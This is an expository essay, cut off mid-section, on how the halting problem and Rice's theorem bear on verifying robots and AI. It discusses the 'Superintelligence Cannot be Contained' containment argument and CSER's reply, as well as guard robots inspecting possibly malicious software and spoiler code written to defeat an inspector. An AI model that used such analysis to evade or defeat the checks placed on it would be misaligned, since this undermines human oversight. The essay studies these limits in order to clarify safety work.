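# The Halting Problem and What Can Be Guaranteed About Robots in the Real World

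## The halting problem and the argument drawn from it

The halting problem is the question of whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. A programmer can often tell by reading the code, but the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and every input, however fast the computer. This result goes back to work that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. It belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can do.

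Since the 2010s several writers have applied Turing's result to robots and self-driving cars. They argue, roughly, that a robot's behaviour comes from a program, and no method can predict what every program will do. They conclude that nobody can guarantee how a robot will behave on a street or in a home, and that people should expect it to fail at some of the hard tasks they give it. This argument from undecidability conflates three claims of very different strength: that no general checker of programs exists, that nobody can check a particular robot, and that a particular robot will fail. Turing proved only the first claim.

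### Turing machines and programs as data

An algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step without judgement or guesswork. Proving that no algorithm does a certain job requires an exact definition of "algorithm", and Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", asks for an algorithm that determines whether a given formula of logic is provable, and Turing showed that there is none.

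A Turing machine has an endless tape, so it never runs out of memory. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of conditions, which textbooks now call states. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a table gives the symbol to write or erase, the direction to move, and the state to enter next. Turing's opening example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each digit.

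Turing defended the claim that these machines cover every algorithm by analysing a person who calculates with pencil and paper. Such a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and can be in only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Each step changes a symbol or shifts the person's attention by a limited distance, and a machine with a suitable table can copy it. Turing admitted that such arguments ultimately appeal to intuition, and he added an outline proof that a quite different definition by the American logician Alonzo Church is equivalent to his own. Later definitions of general computation have also proved equivalent, so results about Turing machines carry over to programs in Python or C.

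A machine's table is a piece of text, and Turing turned the text into a whole number by coding its letters as digits. The machine that prints 0 and 1 becomes a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. Once a program is a number, another program can take it as input. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, which can read the coded table of any other machine and do what that machine would have done. Compilers and virus scanners are everyday programs that take other programs as input. A program can also take its own text as input, and the proof about halting depends on this.

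### Why no program decides halting

Suppose that someone has written a perfect halting checker, `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and returns true if p would stop on x and false if p would run forever. The University of Strathclyde's *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a page of course notes, builds from such a checker a short program with the apt name "spoiler":

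```
define spoiler(x):
    if halts(x, x):
        loop forever
    else:
        return true
```

The spoiler takes the text of a program x, uses the checker to find out whether x would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite.

When the spoiler runs on its own text, the checker is wrong whichever answer it returns. If the checker returns true, the spoiler enters the endless loop and never stops. If the checker returns false, the spoiler returns a value and stops. Therefore, a checker that is never wrong cannot exist.

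The construction only requires that programs can copy their input, branch on a result, return a fixed value and loop, which every commonly used programming language allows. Patching the checker does not help, because the spoiler contains the checker, so the same construction produces a new spoiler for the revised checker.

This proof does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks often credit it to him. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the paper does not even contain the word "halt". Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. He was interested in whether a machine was "circle-free", which means that it prints digits without end.

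Turing proved that no machine can test whether other machines are circle-free by supposing that such a tester existed and building a larger machine around it. The larger machine goes through the whole numbers in order. Whenever the tester finds that a number encodes a circle-free machine, the larger machine computes one digit of that machine's output (digit one for the first such machine, digit two for the next, and so on) and writes it down. Each stage ends in finite time, so the larger machine prints forever and is circle-free. But it eventually reaches the number that encodes itself. It must then compute one of its own digits, which requires computing that same digit first, so it gets no further. This means it is not circle-free, which is a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist.

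Turing went on to prove that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem, and it is equivalent to the halting problem. A question about halting becomes one about printing if we alter the program to print a special symbol just before it stops. A question about printing becomes one about halting if we alter the program to stop when, and only when, it prints the symbol. Such a translation is called a reduction. It is a computable way of turning problem A into problem B, so that a solution to B would give a solution to A. If A is undecidable, B must be undecidable too. The American logician Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved"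 the theorem.

The printing version is the more useful of the two for robots. Replacing "print 0" with "send the command to accelerate" turns Turing's question into a safety question about whether a controller will ever send that command.

If a program stops when it is run, whether after an hour or a century, that shows that it halts. While it is still running, an observer knows only that it has not stopped yet, however long the wait. Halting is therefore confirmable, meaning that some procedure establishes every "yes" in finite time, though it may never establish a "no". A question is decidable if some algorithm always gives the correct answer, yes or no, in finite time. In the programmer's vocabulary of the University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18*, a decision method always halts, while a recognition method may run forever when the right answer is no.

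Some cases of non-halting are easy to detect. If a machine returns to the same state, with the same tape and at the same square, it will repeat itself for ever, and an observer can recognise this. The hard cases never repeat. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each new pair. If the pairs run out, the program will keep testing larger numbers and never print again, but it will always look the same as a program that is about to find the next pair. A general checker would have to settle a question of number theory to tell the two apart.

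Non-halting cannot be confirmable. If it were, one could run two procedures side by side, one waiting for the program to stop and the other waiting for confirmation that it never will. One of them would eventually finish, which would decide the halting problem, and that is impossible. Safety requirements are often unconfirmable too. It is possible to confirm that a controller will at some point send a forbidden command, but not, in general, that it never will. Requiring a robot to always get back to its charger, however many times it leaves, is harder still. This requirement has the form of Turing's circle-free problem, where watching cannot confirm even a "yes", because a million successes do not guarantee another.

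Testing can therefore reveal faults but can never prove that none remain. *Common Sense*, a post on the Connecticut election-integrity site CTVotersCount, draws a similar lesson from the halting problem about voting machines and self-driving cars.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that, like halting, every nontrivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

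A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as squaring its input or sometimes outputting 1. A textual property concerns how the program is written, such as being longer than a thousand lines or containing the word "brake". A checker can settle textual properties like these by reading the whole file. Two programs that do the same thing have the same semantic properties, even if their texts are quite different. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

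One reduction is enough to prove it. Suppose that `squares(t)` correctly determines, for any program t, whether t squares its input. Then the following procedure would solve the halting problem:

```
define halts(p, x):
    write a program t that, given n,
        runs p on x, and afterwards
        returns n * n
    return squares(t)
```

If p halts on x, then t gets past its first instruction and squares n. If p runs forever on x, then t never returns anything, so it does not square n. So `squares(t)` is true exactly when p halts on x. The procedure always finishes, because it only writes out the text of t and passes it to `squares` without running it. A decider for squaring would therefore also decide halting, which is impossible.

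The proof does not depend on squaring. Any program that has the property being decided can replace the last instruction of t, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks that property. Otherwise, the same proof works for the opposite property, which is enough because a method for deciding one also decides the other.

In the theorem, "semantic" refers only to a program's outputs, not to how long the program takes to produce them. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input concerns its behavior, but anyone can decide it by running the program for a thousand steps.

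Rice showed that undecidability remains even if we consider only programs that always finish. For example, suppose a program, on input n, runs p on x for n steps and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program finishes on every n, but it returns 1 for some n exactly when p halts on x. So no algorithm can tell, for every program that always finishes, whether it ever returns 1. A controller that responds promptly to each sensor reading can be a program of this sort if the range of possible readings is unlimited.

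### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. It is sound if it never approves a bad system, and complete if it approves every good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. According to the University of Strathclyde notes, nobody can write an automatic verifier for most programming languages that is both sound and complete for questions such as whether a program will ever output a number between 0 and 100.

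A verifier that always returned a correct verdict would be an algorithm that decides the requirement. If the requirement is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, so every verifier has at least one program on which it gives a wrong verdict, stops without a verdict, or runs forever.

A spoiler built from a real, imperfect checker can show all of these outcomes. If the checker returns true or false about the spoiler, it is wrong, as before. If it returns "don't know", it has abstained, and the spoiler takes the second branch and stops because it did not receive "true". If the checker never finishes, the spoiler never finishes either, because it is still waiting for the result. Someone who knows that the checker abstains or never finishes can correctly predict what the spoiler will do. The checker inside the spoiler cannot correctly decide whether the spoiler halts, but other checkers may be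 able to.

Engineers who care about safety usually give up completeness. Their verifier approves only programs it can prove correct and rejects the rest, including some that would have worked. Programmers then rewrite the rejected code so that the verifier can prove it. Type checkers in many programming languages work this way, rejecting a program for a type mismatch even in a line that would never run. If the engineers have stated the right requirement, undecidability leads to extra work and rejected programs rather than the approval of unsafe ones.

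### The argument in steps

The analyst Steve Wilson summarized the argument in Constellation Research's *Silicon Valley has forgotten Com Sci 101* (2017). Wilson learned about the limits of algorithms as a first-year student in the 1970s and complains that the makers of autonomous vehicles have forgotten them. Wilson doubts that life-and-death decisions can be delegated to a car when a computer cannot even solve the halting problem. In Wilson's view, every algorithm reaches a limit where it will either "tip into unpredictable behavior, or just grind to a halt". People seem to know when to call for help, an ability Wilson considers unexplained but not mystical. A machine would need an algorithm to detect its own failures, but Wilson argues that no universal algorithm of that kind can exist and that any detector will itself sometimes fail.

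With its unspoken premises filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A robot's controller is a program, so whatever holds of all programs holds of it.
2. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether it will halt, or whether it has any other semantic property that some programs have and others lack.
3. Safe behaviour is such a property, so no general checker approves every safe controller and rejects every unsafe one.
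4. Therefore nobody can check this robot's controller, and no detector will catch all its failures.
5. In an open environment, such as a street or a home, where designers cannot list the possible events in advance, a controller that nobody can check will sooner or later meet a situation it cannot handle. It will then act wrongly, or stop without finishing.
6. Therefore people should not give robots life-and-death decisions, and should expect them to fail at some hard tasks.

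The theorems show that no general checker exists, if one grants that "safe" has been written down as a condition on the controller's outputs and that a real computer, whose memory is finite, counts as a Turing machine. They do not establish the claim about this robot. Undecidability concerns an infinite collection of cases. Every checker fails on some program, but it does not follow that there is a program on which every checker fails, still less that the program inside a certain delivery robot is one. Theorems like these are worst-case results, so they do not establish how common the programs are on which a given checker fails. Rice added a qualification straight after the theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Self-Aware Systems' *logic for safety* (2015) argues along these lines that the undecidable cases are abstruse constructions which engineers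 never want to use.

Davis's 1958 formulation concerned a single fixed machine started in different situations. If that machine is universal, no algorithm can determine, for every starting situation, whether it will eventually halt. This result would apply to a robot whose controller ran any program its surroundings fed into it. To get from "there is no general checker" to "nobody can check this robot", one has to show that the robot's controller is of this kind or give some other reason why the available methods fail on it, and Wilson does neither in the essay.

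The same leap occurs in the press. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news item based on an article in the science magazine Futura, concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can create an AI that would fully check another AI and guarantee its safe behaviour under all possible conditions. Rice's theorem excludes an AI that could do this for every other program, but it doesn't settle whether an AI could do it for one other AI written to be easy to check.

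However, a robot that nobody can check may still never fail. The theorems even guarantee that some unapproved programs are faultless. For example, suppose the requirement is that a program never prints 0. If a sound verifier approved every program that meets this requirement, we could always confirm that such a program never prints 0, and the printing problem would be decidable. Because the problem is undecidable, every sound verifier leaves unapproved at least one program that never prints 0. Expecting a robot to fail therefore requires evidence other than the lack of a proof.

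Two of Wilson's phrases make the inference from the theorem look more direct than it is. The claim that every algorithm reaches a limit is not part of the theorem, and it is false of many simple algorithms. The schoolbook method of addition, for example, gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. "Grind to a halt" is also misleading, because in the halting problem a program that halts has finished its work and delivered a result. A car stopped in the road because its planning software has found no answer is more like a program that does not halt. The car's designers can cut off endless planning without having to predict it, by setting a timer that ends the search after a tenth of a second and triggers a simple fallback such as braking or calling a person. Whether braking is a good idea on that stretch of road depends on the traffic.

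Some of Wilson's case has nothing to do with computability. The trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram away from several people and towards one, has no agreed solution, and Wilson argues that nobody can therefore code one.

Edgar Daylight, a computer scientist and historian of computing, had reached a similar conclusion a year before Wilson through a different argument. Despite its title, Daylight's *Wittgenstein — cars — Turing* (2016) does not use the halting theorem. Daylight follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, in doubting that anyone can turn a practical skill such as driving into a set of instructions. A human driver steers around a big rock but not a crumpled newspaper. Daylight wrote that a self-driving car would try to avoid both. People in the car industry told Daylight they would add a rule for each such "corner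 case", a rare situation that the existing rules do not cover. Daylight objected that software should be a compact model of the world and that theirs was turning into a list of exceptions. Daylight wanted developers to test only in clearly bounded areas for the rest of the century. A commenter on the post thought the objection outdated because machine-learned perception is already a compressed model and can absorb new examples without growing in proportion to them. Daylight answered that deep learning also had trouble with corner cases.

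Daylight's *Getting Software Right* (2016) gives the more general reason. Many software errors, perhaps most, arise when people translate the informal world into a formal specification. This is a better reason to expect trouble in an open environment than anything in Turing's paper, and it does not depend on that paper. Even a perfect verifier would only check the controller against its specification, so if the specification leaves out newspapers, the proof will not cover them. By 2018 Daylight had come to regard certain forms of semi-autonomous driving as realistic, but *Cars and Automatic Programming* (2018) still expresses doubt that a car with nobody in the driver's seat could learn to anticipate the taxis, bicycles and pedestrians of both Mumbai and New York, as a young human driver can. Driving records can settle how often such surprises occur and how well a machine copes with them.

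The case for banning robots from life-and-death decisions also requires a comparison with humans, because human drivers fail too. Daylight made one in an earlier post on self-driving cars, arguing that a drunken driver causes local havoc at worst, while a software bug or security hole in self-driving cars could lead to disaster on a global scale. The strength of this comparison depends on how many cars share the same software and network, not on the halting problem.

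## Thought experiments in which no program can pick the right action

Some writers use the fact that no general checker exists to argue that a robot will fail. They describe a robot that can act rightly only if it correctly answers an undecidable question about a piece of software. Whatever program controls this robot, the robot will handle some software wrongly.

### The engineer and the railway switch

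Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, based such a thought experiment on the trolley problem. They were responding to proposals to program lethal autonomous weapons with rules such as the Geneva Conventions, which would supposedly make the weapons morally superior to human soldiers.

Englert and colleagues begin with the familiar dilemma in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children, and the only other track leads to some workmen, whom it would badly injure. Neither choice is simply right. They then change the story so that a right choice exists but nobody on the scene can recognise it. A villainess is standing at the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. In one version, she is renouncing evil at that moment and will leave the switch alone. In another, she pulls the lever,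 but the switch has rusted and will not move. In both versions, shooting her would injure her unnecessarily. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that a human would do no better than a robot in any of these cases.

In the last case, no information is missing. The villainess, who seems to have reformed, has engineered a new automatic control for the switch. She delivers it in person, along with the source code. The software may work properly, or it may, on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals, send a train onto a track where people are working. Hidden code of this kind exists. The Michelangelo virus, for example, activated only on a particular date.

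In one thought experiment, a robot guard must detain an engineer while it checks her railway software. It should release her if the software would never misdirect a train on any input, and keep her in custody otherwise. The robot has all of the code, which determines the right action, and unlimited time to check it. But no program for the robot picks the right action for every piece of software the engineer might deliver. This is a version of Turing's printing problem, which is to decide whether a program ever prints a given symbol, with misdirecting a train in place of printing the symbol.

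In the final version, the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, which means that for some fixed number c, it stops within c·n + c steps on any input of n binary digits. This seems to remove the difficulty, because the halting problem is about programs that may run forever and hers never does. The robot can try the software on any input and know in advance when the run will end.

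Proposition 10 of the paper shows that the robot's problem is still undecidable. It concerns a program A, a marked instruction i in that program, and a number c for which A keeps the linear-time promise. No algorithm can determine, in every such case, whether some input makes A reach instruction i. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take any program B and any input y, and write this program:

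```
define A(z):
    n = number of digits in z
    run B on y for at most n steps
    if B has stopped:
        misdirect the train      (instruction i)
    else:
        stop
```

A uses only the length of its input. A known technique lets it simulate B and count the steps with total work proportional to n, so A satisfies the promise. If B stops on y after a million steps, every input of a million digits or more misdirects the train, and if B never stops, no input does. A robot that always judged A correctly would therefore decide whether B halts on y.

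The promise limits how long each run takes, but not how many inputs the robot has to consider. Rice had used much the same construction for programs that always finish. Englert and colleagues showed that it also works for programs that finish quickly, as the software in a control system must. But the proof needs inputs of unlimited length, which no real switch receives.

The robot can avoid letting malicious software through despite the undecidability. It can hold the engineer while it tests her software on one input after another. This rightly keeps every guilty engineer in custody, but it also means that the robot never releases an innocent one. It could release many innocent engineers by also looking for proofs that their software is safe, but it could not release them all without sometimes releasing a guilty one.

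An engineer who has read the robot's program can exploit this limit. She can write software that simulates the robot's inspection of that same software and misdirects a train if the robot lets her go. This software is the spoiler from the halting proof. The attack can work against a careless robot, but she gains nothing if the robot releases nobody without a valid proof, because it never releases her, so the software never does any harm.

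Englert and colleagues describe their result as a situation in which a robot provably cannot decide which of two choices is right. Strictly, each robot fails on some occasion, but there is no occasion on which every possible robot fails, because either a crude robot that releases everybody or one that detains everybody does the right thing, whatever the engineer has delivered.

The proof is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how common the difficult cases are. According to the paper, they "might or might not be rare". It is also unclear what "most programs" means when there are infinitely many, since the proportions depend on how one encodes programs as text.

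### From the switch to autonomous weapons

In the military version of the story, set in the future, self-driving vehicles travel in tightly spaced convoys, and terrorists tamper with the control software to make whole convoys crash. The army sends out drones that land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots. The drones are supposed to use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. By Proposition 10, for any such drone there is some autopilot that it will misjudge or never finish inspecting.

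Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a morally acceptable choice exists. They support a ban and think it best never to develop them. They also foresee that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction.

The theorem alone does not justify a ban, because justifying one also requires comparing the machines with the people who would otherwise do the job. Englert and colleagues decline to make that comparison, leaving open whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's code correctly and whether human thought is computable. They also worry about who is liable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and about governments using untraceable machines for deniable attacks. These worries are a separate argument for a ban and would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

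In case people build autonomous machines anyway, the paper recommends a registered legal custodian for each robot, secure event logs, and official approval of each model. To get approval, the maker would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The same rule would help the robot at the railway switch. It could demand a proof along with the code, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends, even though finding one may be very hard. An honest engineer would then have a reason to write software that she could prove safe.

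Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to ask whether a robot will reach a decision at all. A military drone is about to strike enemy aircraft when it detects civilians near the target, apparently human shields. If the drone never finishes calculating whether to abort, it carries on with the strike. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone will always decide, and argues that the halting problem rules out such a machine. Since a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, Passamonti concludes that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents.

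But the halting problem does not rule out a checking machine for this particular drone. The designers could also give the drone a timer, as with the car stalled in the road, and have it abort the strike if time runs out. The drone may still decide wrongly, and so may the human operator, who Passamonti assumes would always reach a decision.

### A program that predicts harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that somebody has defined harm to humans precisely. Containing the machine then takes two programs. `Harm(R, D)` determines whether running the machine's program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, would harm humans. `Control(R, D)` blocks the run if it would harm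 humans and allows it otherwise. `Harm` has to predict the outcome without letting R affect the world, since the test itself could otherwise do the damage.

To prove that `Harm` cannot exist, they define another program:

```
define HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

T is any Turing machine and I is any input for it. T has no connection to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone. `HarmHumans` is a routine that hurts people and finishes in finite time. `HaltHarm` reaches this routine exactly when T halts on I, so `Harm` would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

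This result is an instance of Rice's theorem, and by itself it concerns the collection of all programs. To reach a conclusion about a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include every program a universal machine can run, and that its language includes `HarmHumans`. The machine could then receive `HaltHarm` with any T and I, so no algorithm could predict, for every state of the world, whether the machine would do harm. Wilson's version of the argument lacks this step, which makes the argument valid for a machine that will execute whatever it receives, including harmful commands.

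Even for such a machine, the theorem does not mean that harm will occur. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if the controller is both sound and complete, meaning that it stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocked every doubtful run would prevent all the harm but would not qualify. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would forgo the machine's enormous benefits. This is a reasonable objection, but it concerns lost benefits, and the theorem does not indicate how large the loss would be. They also write that the best one can hope for in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors could be unnecessary refusals.

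### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

Many press reports presented the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts the theorem but argues that it does not rule out practical work on safe AI.

Their main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Despite the theorem, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers routinely work out some of the consequences of much longer programs. CSER draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure will prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easier to verify,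 and researchers have proved that an entire operating system is correctly implemented.

In its reply, CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent machine may run any program. It argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, as Turing observed, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. CSER does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict, and it calls the unintended consequences that complex programs can have a great potential source of risk.

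The same dispute came up in a forum thread, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, where somebody asked whether the theorem prevents one AI from learning anything useful by reading another's source code. One person answered that a program containing only "return 0" provably halts. Another pointed to Idris and Coq, programming languages in which every program that passes the type checker must halt. This is a good answer to the halting question, but it does not settle whether a program is safe. The program A in the railway proof always halts, so somebody could write it in such a language, but whether A ever misdirects a train would still be undecidable in general.

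Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the argument that programs can be carefully chosen to avoid the problem. They acknowledge that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs and inputs and has helped in applications such as train scheduling. But they argue that these restrictions cannot apply to a superintelligent machine, because it would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think people will need machines this general to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

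The counter-reply is partly convincing, because designers do not always choose the programs their machines run. A phone runs apps that its manufacturer did not write, and a household robot might download new skills or write code for an unfamiliar job. Likewise, the guard at the railway switch has no say in what the engineer delivers. Machine learning also weakens CSER's picture of an engineer who selects transparent code, since engineers choose how to train a neural network but do not set its millions of parameters individually.

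A machine that can run any program may still have properties that are easy to establish. Suppose a robot has a separate circuit between its computer and its motors that cuts the power whenever the robot exceeds walking pace. An engineer can examine the circuit, motors and brakes and show that the robot will not keep driving faster than that, without knowing anything about the programs on the computer. The proof about `HaltHarm` only works if an arbitrary program can go on to call `HarmHumans` when it finishes, so it no longer applies if the designers keep that command out of reach of imported programs. This is practical for a harm such as excessive speed, but much less practical for a machine that could do harm by giving persuasive bad advice, because there is no single command to block.

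The machine could also reject any program without a proof of safety. It would then reject some useful programs, perhaps a great many. Alfonseca and colleagues do not show that work on epidemics or climate change depends on running those programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues give the busy beaver as an example of a hard problem. It is the n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, the five-state case was unsettled, and about 40 machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) has since shown that a five-state machine can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before it halts, in a proof that required a computer-assisted analysis of 181,385,789 machines. Mathematicians were able to deal with every machine of this size despite undecidability, but as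 Alfonseca and colleagues point out, undecidability means that the methods must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. Robot controllers are far larger than five-state machines, but their designers can avoid the strange behaviour that a busy beaver search has to confront.

### A program that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

A short program can show the difference between a single program and a general checker. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, and it puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when the following inequality holds for every whole number n from 1 upwards:

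```
σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) · log(H(n))
```

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so σ(6) is 12, while the right-hand side is about 12.83. For n = 12 the two sides are closer, at 28 and about 28.32.

The proof relies on earlier work by the mathematician Guy Robin. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(n) stays below a bound of Robin's for every n above 5040, and that bound is lower than the right-hand side of Lagarias's inequality. A computer check confirmed the inequality for n up to 5040. If the hypothesis is false, σ(n) exceeds Robin's bound by enough to break Lagarias's inequality for infinitely many n.

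Now suppose that a robot's controller contains this program:

```
n = 1
repeat forever:
    if the inequality fails for n:
        accelerate      (forbidden)
    n = n + 1
```

At n = 1 both sides equal 1, so the inequality holds. For larger n, the program calculates enough decimal places to determine which side is greater. It sends the forbidden command if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

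Mathematicians have built Turing machines of this kind. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes one with 5,372 states, based on a different inequality that needs no logarithms, and later work reduced the number to 744. A similar machine for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has 25 states.

Until November 2026, nobody could certify that the robot would never accelerate, even though anyone could read the program and understand every line. The program would have passed any feasible test whether or not it was safe. Lagarias showed that any counterexample to the inequality would be very large, and that counterexamples would be very rare even if the hypothesis were false.

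On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. It confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, passed similar checks.

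The hypothesis and Lagarias's theorem imply that the inequality never fails, so the program never sends the forbidden command. If the code calculates both sides correctly, the program is now certified. The same program was just as safe before the proof. The proof changed what people knew about it, so the claim that nobody could check this controller was true in October 2026 but no longer true by the end of November.

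The question about this program was therefore decidable even while it was unsolved. An algorithm that only prints "safe" would have given the right answer all along, but people had no reason to trust that answer.

A general checker could have determined whether this program was safe without any number theory, and done the same for the program based on Goldbach's conjecture. Turing's theorem rules out such a checker, and the new proof does not change that. If engineers add the Riemann hypothesis to an existing verifier, it can approve this program and others that depend on the same fact, but it will still fail to approve infinitely many safe programs.

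Some single programs are harder to certify than this one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a 748-state machine tied to the standard axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians base most of their proofs. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from them can establish that it does. Stronger axioms can settle the question, but there will then be another machine whose behavior they cannot settle. An engineer who found such a program inside a robot's controller could delete it, which would be easier than turning to stronger axioms.

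The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also relevant to handling software that its recipients did not choose. The Lean developers received millions of lines that they had not written, and they certified the proof before Rubinstein's account for human readers was finished. They did not have to trust the source, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. The robot guard at the railway switch would be in much the same position if the engineer had to deliver a proof with her software.

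## Proofs about checking a robot's program

The guard at the railway switch inspects software that somebody else wrote. An inspector might instead read the guard's own program and try to prove that the guard will always obey the law. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) proved that no inspector can do this for every robot. They considered the railway story "a somewhat special problem" and wanted a result that covers almost any rule. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) generalised the result, using a simpler model of a robot.

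### Why Rice's theorem is not enough

Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return. A delivery robot's program runs until someone switches it off, so it never returns a final result. In Rice's sense, a robot that delivers parcels all day therefore computes the same function as one that drives in circles, and no semantic property of the kind Rice studied can distinguish them.

One could instead consider a single pass of the robot's control cycle, in which it reads its sensors, chooses an action and carries it out. But each pass has to end within a fixed time, because a robot that takes too long will hit the pedestrian. The program in the proof of Rice's theorem first runs another program to the end, however long that takes, and a robot that did this within one pass would freeze. The proof also joins two programs into one, which may make no sense if they were written for robots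 of different designs.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues the opposite, that Rice's theorem applies directly. It treats an agent as a function that turns a task and some random numbers into a complete history of the interaction. This supplies the missing result, but Rice's theorem is about the collection of all computable functions, including those that give no answer on some inputs. Robots that always respond on time form a smaller collection, and a question that is undecidable for a large collection may be decidable for part of it. A proof of undecidability for robots therefore needs hard cases that are themselves robots, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen constructed.

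### The delivery robot that simulates a Turing machine

In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a robot repeats one cycle for ever. It reads a situation s from its sensors, which can send only finitely many different signals, and produces a behaviour b. The pair (s, b) is an interaction, and a run of the robot is an endless stream of them:

```
(s0, b0) (s1, b1) (s2, b2) ...
```

The robot executes at most a fixed number of instructions in each cycle. A rule, such as obeying the traffic laws, is a set of permitted streams, and a robot satisfies the rule if every stream it can produce is in the set. As in Rice's theorem, a rule is non-trivial if some but not all robots satisfy it.

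The proof relies on idle robots, which do nothing visible but can still compute internally. It also requires the rule to be "regular", which means that it meets two conditions:

1. If a stream breaks the rule, it still breaks the rule after any finite period of idling is added at the front.
2. If a stream of pure idling breaks the rule, it still does so after any finite period of activity is added at the front.

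Take the rule that a delivery robot never exceeds walking pace. An idle robot satisfies it, and some other robot, the speeder, does not. Now choose any Turing machine T with any input, and give the delivery robot this program:

```
halted = false
repeat forever:
    read the sensors
    if halted:
        act as the speeder would
    else:
        stand still
        simulate one more step of T
        if T has stopped: halted = true
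```

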